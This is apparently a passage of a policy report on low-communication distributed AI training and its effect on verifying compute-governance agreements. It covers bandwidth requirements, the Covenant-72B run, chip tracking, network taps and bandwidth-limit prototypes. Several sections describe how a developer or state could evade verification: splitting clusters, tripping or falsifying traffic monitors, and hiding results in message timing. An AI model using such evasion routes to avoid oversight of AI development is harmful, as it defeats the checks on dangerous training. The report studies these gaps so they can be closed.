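For eight sites and one-second steps, the required bandwidth falls from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second, a factor of about 236. Exchanging data less often and sending it while computation continues reduce the requirement by a factor of 60, and compression reduces it by another factor of four.

A larger model would need faster links. If the required bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with five-second steps would need about 14 gigabits per second between sites, compared with more than 3,000 gigabits per second for conventional training. Meta gave each accelerator in the Llama 3 cluster a 400-gigabit-per-second link, so a whole site's connection could be much slower than a single chip's.

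Google also ran a real test, training a model with 12 billion parameters in eight groups spread over the American Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to Google's announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026). Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data centre, whereas conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a conventional run across several sites would have reserved more bandwidth. The test is still good evidence that the method can work over long distances.

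The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size in the quality tests, they averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training.

### A 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet

The largest completed run of this kind in the 2026 literature trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anybody with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed over time. Up to 20 took part in any one round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded their work.

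Each participant trained for 30 local steps, which took 20 minutes, and then shared a heavily compressed update. From every 4,096 numbers in the update, the software sent only the 64 largest. It used two bits for each value and 12 for its position, instead of 32 bits for every number. The compression factor is therefore

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

The software recorded what it left out of each update and added it to later ones, so small changes were delayed instead of lost. This probably explains why two bits were enough. Google's researchers, who did not describe keeping such a record, found that two-bit updates badly damaged their models.

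Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, which left the accelerators busy 94.5 percent of the time. They also report that participants had internet speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at those speeds an exchange would take much longer than 70 seconds. By the formula above, one update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the updates of 19 others would take another ten minutes. The reported time would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would mean connections of roughly 1 to 4 gigabits per second. Such connections are common in data centres, but most homes do not have them. If the speeds are correct as printed, the accelerators would have been busy only about 62 percent of the time.

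Even that would be notable for a network that costs almost nothing compared with a cluster's. The model is comparable to conventionally trained models of similar size, though not to the best current ones. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens, and its training data was different, so the comparison shows only that slow links did not ruin the model.

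### What the saving costs

The main drawback is that training becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI calculates, from earlier DiLoCo experiments, that going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much computation to get an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 64 groups would need 2.25 times as much and 10,000 groups about six times. The last figure is a long extrapolation, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also reports that, for the same amount of computation, results get worse as developers add groups or local steps.

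A plausible explanation for the loss is that the groups' changes partly cancel when the software averages them. Each group trains separately on different data, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the groups change their parameters in almost unrelated directions. With 16 groups, the average change is only about a quarter as large as each group's own. Google's version restores the size of the change, which helped considerably at 16 groups, but image scores were still lower than with eight, at 33.6 compared with 37.6. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce the difference.

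Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 may be too small a loss for Google's benchmarks to detect, which could explain why Google found little or no loss with eight groups. In Google's tests, ten times as much training data raised a small model's average text score by 6.7 points. At that rate, 1.5 times as much would add about 1.2 points, which is less than the 1.5-point spread among the scores for runs with two, four, eight and 16 groups. Google may have reduced the loss, but these results don't rule out that a large part of it remains.

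Memory also limits how small a group can be, because each group has to hold the whole model. Xu and colleagues calculated that a group would need at least 102 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, so a few scattered chips are not enough for a large model. Even for Covenant-72B, participants with eight B200s had to keep moving some of the data out of the accelerators' memory and back. Some developers avoid this limit by dividing the model among distant computers, but the models trained this way in Epoch AI's survey have at most about 8 billion parameters.

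Nobody has publicly shown that low-communication training works at the scale of the largest models. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes a study that correctly predicted DiLoCo's results for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters but only simulated models the size of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* observes that DiLoCo's exchanges still use a lot of bandwidth and cope badly with delays and failures. It proposes a newer variant, tested on models of up to about a billion parameters. Epoch AI notes that many of the proposed improvements have not been tried together, but still expects that bandwidth will not limit such runs.

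Reinforcement learning works better over slow links than the earlier stages of training do. The computers that generate answers do not need to communicate with each other, and they can use a version of the model that is a few updates old while they wait for the new one. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's training run for a 32-billion-parameter model, the scattered machines that generated text used four times as much computation as those that updated the model. As developers devote more of their computation to reinforcement learning, a smaller share of it depends on a dense network.

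### The distance from frontier runs

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, this gives 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/80 of the computation for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's survey, which appeared while Covenant-72B was in training, found that the largest completed runs over the internet had used about 1/1,000 of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network had about 1/300 of the effective computing power of a leading AI data centre.

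Internet-based training runs have been catching up with frontier runs. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the rates will hold, because volunteer networks would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much money behind it as bitcoin mining might reach 3 × 10²⁷.

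This reasoning is less reassuring about a hidden cluster. Epoch AI questions whether volunteers can gather enough chips, not whether the method would work if they did. A state or large company might already have the chips, and its sites could have better connections than Covenant-72B's participants had.

Some advanced models also need less computation than outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which contains the company's data on how its models have improved. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning. The author considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. A reply points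 out that the statement does not rule out the company's largest models having used more.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is still about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's training run. But 100,000 H100s working at the speed Meta achieved for Llama 3 could finish it in 29 days, or in about 43 days if low-communication training needed 1.5 times as much computation. The extra computation would delay the owner of the imagined 130-megawatt site by two weeks. If dangerous models need less computation than expected, an agreement has to set a lower cap, and verifiers have to find smaller clusters.

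### Slower links and absent links

DeepSeek-V3 is a well-known example of a strong model trained on restricted hardware, but it does not show that networks are unimportant. The American export rules of October 2022 restricted chips partly by the speed of their links. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China whose NVLink connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, according to its technical report.

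DeepSeek's engineers adapted training to the slower links. They avoided tensor parallelism, which would have put the heaviest load on NVLink, and limited each token to experts in at most four servers. They also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. This took effort, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication instead of calculation.

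Although DeepSeek's links were slower, every accelerator still had its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection to other servers, as in Meta's Llama 3 cluster. A full two-layer network for 2,048 accelerators needs about 96 switches and up to 8,192 transceivers, so a cluster like DeepSeek's would leave the usual evidence of networking equipment. The case shows that limiting link speed does little to stop a skilled developer, but not that a developer can train such a model without a dense network, because DeepSeek had one.

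Covenant-72B comes closer to showing that, but only for the links between groups. Its participants' accelerators sat together in servers with fast internal connections. Google's groups were also ordinary, smaller clusters, and each exchanged data internally at every step.

### What happens to the equipment trail

Low-communication training has the largest effect on the links between distant sites. Companies can already train conventionally across several sites. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what conventional training would require for a very large run across 23 sites that draw 10 gigawatts in total and synchronise at every step.

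Each site would need links of 6 million gigabits per second to each of its neighbours. This would require about 120 pairs of fibres along a 4,800-kilometre route, and 240 large switches at each site for the long-distance traffic alone. Epoch AI puts the cost of the fibre and switches at $410 million. The links would also need roughly 350,000 long-distance transceivers, because each pair carries 64 channels and every channel needs a transceiver at both ends. Nobody could order and install all this without attracting attention.

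If low-communication training cut traffic as much as in Google's simulation, one pair of fibres could replace the 120 pairs. Smaller runs would leave almost no networking evidence, because they would need only a few gigabits per second, which one port on an ordinary switch can carry. A 100-megawatt bitcoin mine needs about a hundredth of that to communicate with its pool, but purchase records would not show the difference.

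Within a site, the saving comes from the upper layers of switches and is much smaller. In the earlier comparison of networks for 16,384 accelerators, eight separate two-layer networks needed two-thirds as many transceivers as one three-layer network, because each group still needs the lower layers to connect its servers.

Lost efficiency can cancel even this saving. An owner who bought 1.5 times as many accelerators to compensate would need as many transceivers as for a single conventional cluster. The extra chips would also need about 65 megawatts more power at the imagined site. An owner with enough time could train for longer instead, so the extra purchases are likely but not certain.

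Splitting a cluster hides the location of its equipment more than the quantity. A verifier could still compare a country's total imports with its declared accelerators without knowing where any site is. But if the verifier assumed three-layer networks with six transceivers per accelerator, and the real networks had two layers and four transceivers per accelerator, the estimate of undeclared accelerators would be a third too low. The error could grow as manufacturers put more accelerators into each rack, because more of the traffic between accelerators would then stay on scale-up links that arrive with the chips.

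Spreading training across sites does more to weaken evidence about individual sites. Several medium-sized loads are less conspicuous than a single 130-megawatt load, and each site's switch order looks more like an ordinary cloud company's. An inspector who found only a modest network at one site could no longer rule out its use in training a large model, because it might be one of several sites training the model together.

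Training over slow links still requires the chips, and tends to require more of them because it is less efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that developers could undermine rules based only on cluster size, though at a cost, and that measures such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection would help counter this.

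## The alternative of tracking chips and measuring the network on site

Training over slow links greatly reduces the need for networking equipment but not for chips, which strengthens the case for tracking chips instead. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards because they doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres.

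### Following chips from the factory

Tracking chips would start with an inventory. Owners would report the chips they have, inspectors would check the reports, and monitors at fabrication plants would record each new chip. The verifier would then have to make sure the chips stay where their owners say they are. Security cameras in declared data centres could do this with present technology.

Manufacturers could also build chips whose location can be checked remotely. Servers in known places would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The weak point is the chip's secret signing key, because anyone who extracted it could send replies from somewhere else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that honest owners would benefit too, since they could show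 that they had not passed chips to restricted buyers.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings mainly because a developer could split a large run among small sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could hide sites of that size. The state might not need the public grid, because naval reactors each have an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and the US Navy alone has at least 100 of them. The amount of work AI chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years the same computation would need a quarter of the power.

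They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen, but inspectors who visited every sizeable data centre would still find many with no AI chips. Some of those sites run classified government networks, and states would be reluctant to let inspectors in. Chip production, by contrast, is concentrated in fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

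These arguments compare chips with buildings, so they don't show whether chips are a better target than switches and transceivers. An investigator can also trace switches through their supply chain, and could in principle notice in sales records the purchases for a 6-megawatt site that no satellite would pick out. Scher and Thiergart themselves conclude that an agreement would do best to monitor both chips and data centres.

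### Chips compared with network equipment

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists four properties that make large-scale computing suitable for regulation: it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can deny it to someone), quantifiable, and made by few companies. Network equipment has some of these properties, but generally to a lesser degree. The table applies the prices and ratios from earlier sections to a site with 100,000 accelerators.

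| | AI chips | Switches | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced chips, and three companies make the memory | Broadcom and Nvidia lead in the fastest switch chips | Three companies have half the market, and many others share the rest |
| Price of one | About $31,000 for an H100 | About $44,000 with 64 ports | $199 to $1,000 at 400 gigabits per second |
| Number at the site | 100,000 | About 2,500 to 8,000 | 150,000 to 600,000 |
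| Substitutes | Weaker chips in larger numbers | Fewer layers, or direct links between chips | Copper, optics inside switches, or slower links |
| Existing controls | US licences for advanced chips sent to China | Licences for some specialised models | Generally none |

The most important difference is that a chip count measures computing power more directly than a transceiver count. A monitor that loses track of 1,000 H100s knows how much computing power is missing, but 1,000 missing transceivers could serve anywhere from about 170 to 670 accelerators in the usual designs.

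Switches seem easier to track than transceivers. A site needs only a few thousand, and each costs more than an H100, so a verifier could feasibly track each one. Counting switches would still give only a rough estimate of the number of accelerators, especially for Google's chips, which link directly to one another.

Chips are also harder to do without than a high-bandwidth network. An owner with a weaker network can use low-communication training, with some loss of efficiency, but one with weaker chips has to buy more of them, which gives a monitor more to find.

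Chip tracking also has gaps. Millions of chips went into use before anyone tracked them, and smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands into China. Export licences leave records only for some destinations. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). China also makes its own accelerators and could falsify its production reports for them, as it could for transceivers. But chip plants are probably easier to watch than transceiver factories, because there are fewer of them and they are much harder to build.

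*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how much work it would take to close these gaps. Its commentary proposes going through several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Governments would buy chips from small owners, and would buy even broken chips so that nobody could repair them for use at an unmonitored site. Police would run sting operations against smugglers. According to the commentary, even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

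A chip count is therefore the better main method, and network records are most useful for clusters that the count has missed. At 130 megawatts, a cluster's power supply, heat and staff are probably all harder to conceal than its switches. Large sites need transmission lines and substations, which are visible even in public satellite images, and waste heat or a whistleblower can also reveal such a site. But network equipment is better evidence than power or heat of what the site is for.

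### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

The network can also provide evidence at sites that a verifier already knows about. Traffic between groups of accelerators might show whether a cloud company uses them to train models or to serve them, which purchase records cannot show.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to connect to other chips. Such a group can serve a model by itself but cannot exchange gradients with other groups fast enough for a large conventional training run. An inspector can therefore check the speed of the connections without learning what the chips are computing.

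Scher and Thiergart work out how slow the connections would have to be, using groups of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B. In conventional training, each group would send a full set of gradients, about 812 gigabytes, every 6.2 seconds:

812 gigabytes / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second.

For serving, they start from Meta's report that 16 accelerators can read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. At that rate a group of 128 would read 40,000. The model knows about 128,000 different tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one:

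40,000 × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. Low-communication training would narrow the gap, so they assume that a violator could exchange updates a hundred times less often and make each one a hundred times smaller, which would cut the requirement to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, which would make even this kind of training about a hundred times slower.

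They also check pipeline parallelism between groups. Under the limit, the groups could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if they compressed their intermediate results a hundredfold. Meta's training run processed 2.6 million per second.

At the limit of 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group would take 75 days. Operators would therefore need equipment that allowed an occasional fast transfer, perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used those periods to exchange training updates. Scher and Thiergart present the numbers as an illustration and warn that their allowance for low-communication training is very rough.

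### A prototype with four accelerators

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of the idea on real hardware. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert if traffic was too high.

They trained two models across the servers, Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Serving text with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced about 10 kilobytes per second, at least 200,000 times less. They set a limit of 1 megabyte per second and added an alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour to catch traffic missed by the 15-second readings.

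The text model ran on only one of the servers, so its traffic was almost entirely prompts and answers. This is a fair test if inspectors draw the boundary around all the accelerators that serve one copy of a model, but not if they draw it around each server at a company like DeepSeek, which has spread one copy over more than a hundred accelerators. The experiment also left out cache transfers between prefill and decode machines.

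Images came closer to the limit of 1 megabyte per second. Generating one every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second, so a busy image service would exceed the limit unless it compressed its output or negotiated an exception. Video used less of the link because each clip takes much longer to generate. Text could also exceed the limit, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 megabytes per second for a 72-accelerator DeepSeek unit, although better compression of the tokens would lower that figure.

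They then tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, exchanging an update only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. If the limit had physically capped bandwidth instead of triggering an alert, one uncompressed 16-gigabyte update would have taken more than four hours to send.

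This was the basic form of DiLoCo, and newer methods come much closer to fitting within the limit. At 1 megabyte per second, a participant in the Covenant-72B run would need 33 minutes to upload its compressed 2-gigabyte update, while training between exchanges took 20 minutes. It would also have to receive the other participants' updates, so the limit would slow such a run considerably, but probably not a hundredfold. Longer periods of separate training or stronger compression could reduce the delay. A verifier would have to lower the limit as these methods improved, which would leave less bandwidth for serving.

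Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning. In such training, sending a trillion updated parameters of one byte each to the accelerators that generate text would take more than 11 days at 1 megabyte per second. But a developer could avoid most of this traffic with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list LoRA among the methods that might defeat the limits.

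The most serious weakness of the prototype is that the monitor runs on the operator's own machines, where, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, the operator could easily falsify its readings. They cite another prototype, by a group called Amodo, that enforces the limit on a dedicated processor and would be harder to tamper with. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and radio links. The experiment is good evidence that simple training and simple serving produce very different traffic, and that an engineering team could install a monitor in a couple of weeks. But it used only four accelerators, so it can't show whether the difference survives in a commercial cluster whose owner is trying to hide something.

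### Taps that record what passes through

A bandwidth limit restricts only how much data moves, whereas a network tap copies the data, or a fingerprint of it, so that an inspector can later check what the accelerators were doing. For fibre, the tap can be a passive splitter that diverts part of the light and lets the rest through. Copper carries most of the traffic inside a rack and is much harder to tap. Cankaya expects that tapping it would require modified switch chips or extra electronics in the cable, and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

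The cost of the taps depends on where they go. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of the site, where relatively little data enters and leaves, would have an initial cost of less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre. Taps on the optical links between accelerators would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably have to sample the traffic, because there is too much of it to record in full.

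The main difficulty is that the inspector needs to know that the record is complete, but the operator does not want to reveal customers' data or its own models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every connection to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of each message, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the message, and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the messages. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes and requires the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it gives the same output.

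An operator could try to smuggle results out in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their address labels. The gateway therefore forwards messages on its own schedule and overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate. To protect the operator, a passive splitter on the inspector's line shows it every bit the inspector receives. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied.

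A tap at the edge would make it hard to get the finished model out of the building without leaving a record, but it would not stop a secret job from running. Cankaya and colleagues also exclude undeclared sites from their design. Taps and bandwidth limits can help with a cloud company that lies about its work, but someone has to find a cluster disguised as a bitcoin mine before anyone can install them there.

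### Link speed in legal definitions

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have used link speed more simply, to define which chips or clusters a rule covers. None of the four tests in the table below appears to be in force. The tests measure different things, so the gigabits-per-second column gives only a sense of scale. The last row shows the prototype's limit for comparison.

| Text | What it measures | Gigabits per second | Status |
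|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, October 2022 | Data in and out of one chip, both directions added together | 4,800 | Test dropped in November 2023 |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Networking within a cluster | More than 100 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed US reporting rule, September 2024 | Networking within a cluster | More than 300 | A proposal, based on the revoked order |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence, 2025 | Total between all servers in a cluster | More than 25 | Never adopted |
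| Prototype, July 2026 | Traffic between two servers | 0.008 | Experiment |

The American export rule of October 2022 applied to powerful chips whose links also reached a threshold speed. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes per second, not counting links to the chip's memory. Nvidia gave the H800 slower links to stay below it. The government dropped the threshold with effect from 17 November 2023, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Baker McKenzie says the change was meant to counter such workarounds.

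The replacement tests were total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and the same figure relative to the chip's size. Mondaq lists 4,800 as one of the main thresholds for total processing performance. An H100 and an H800 both score 15,824 because link speed doesn't affect the score, so slow links no longer exempt advanced chips from US controls.

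Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Accounts of its link-speed threshold differ because the order set it at 100 gigabits per second, and the department proposed raising it to 300 in September 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2024). The proposed rule would have required companies to report every quarter (Federal Register, 2024).

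A cluster also had to be capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The 100,000 H100s in the imagined 130-megawatt mine could perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, just below this threshold.

The definition in the proposed rule does not specify whether the 300 gigabits per second apply to a single link or to everything a machine can send. OpenAI's largest training network, one of the fastest in the world, gives each accelerator 800 gigabits per second, split across eight links of 100. It would have fallen below both thresholds if officials had looked at each link separately. President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a legal note on CustomsMobile.

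The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) avoids this problem by adding up the bandwidth between all the servers. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over any network. Three ordinary eight-accelerator servers in one building would be enough to require monitoring. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because links in AI clusters are faster than that but almost no internet connections outside data centres are, so private individuals would not break the rule by accident.

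Low-communication training fits under that threshold. By the estimate in the previous section, eight sites could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B over links of about 14 gigabits per second. The draft forbids this because the sites would be working together, but MIRI admits in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the ban would be hard to enforce. A violator could scatter thousands of small groups of chips, each below the size limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

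MIRI closed the gap by limiting memory instead of lowering the link speed. Any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, now also needs monitoring. Without this limit, an owner could have used older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. About 50 A100s match the computing power of 16 H100s but have three times the memory, enough to hold a much larger model. MIRI calculates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run and forces the violator to set up five times as many groups. Such a network would have tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit every one.
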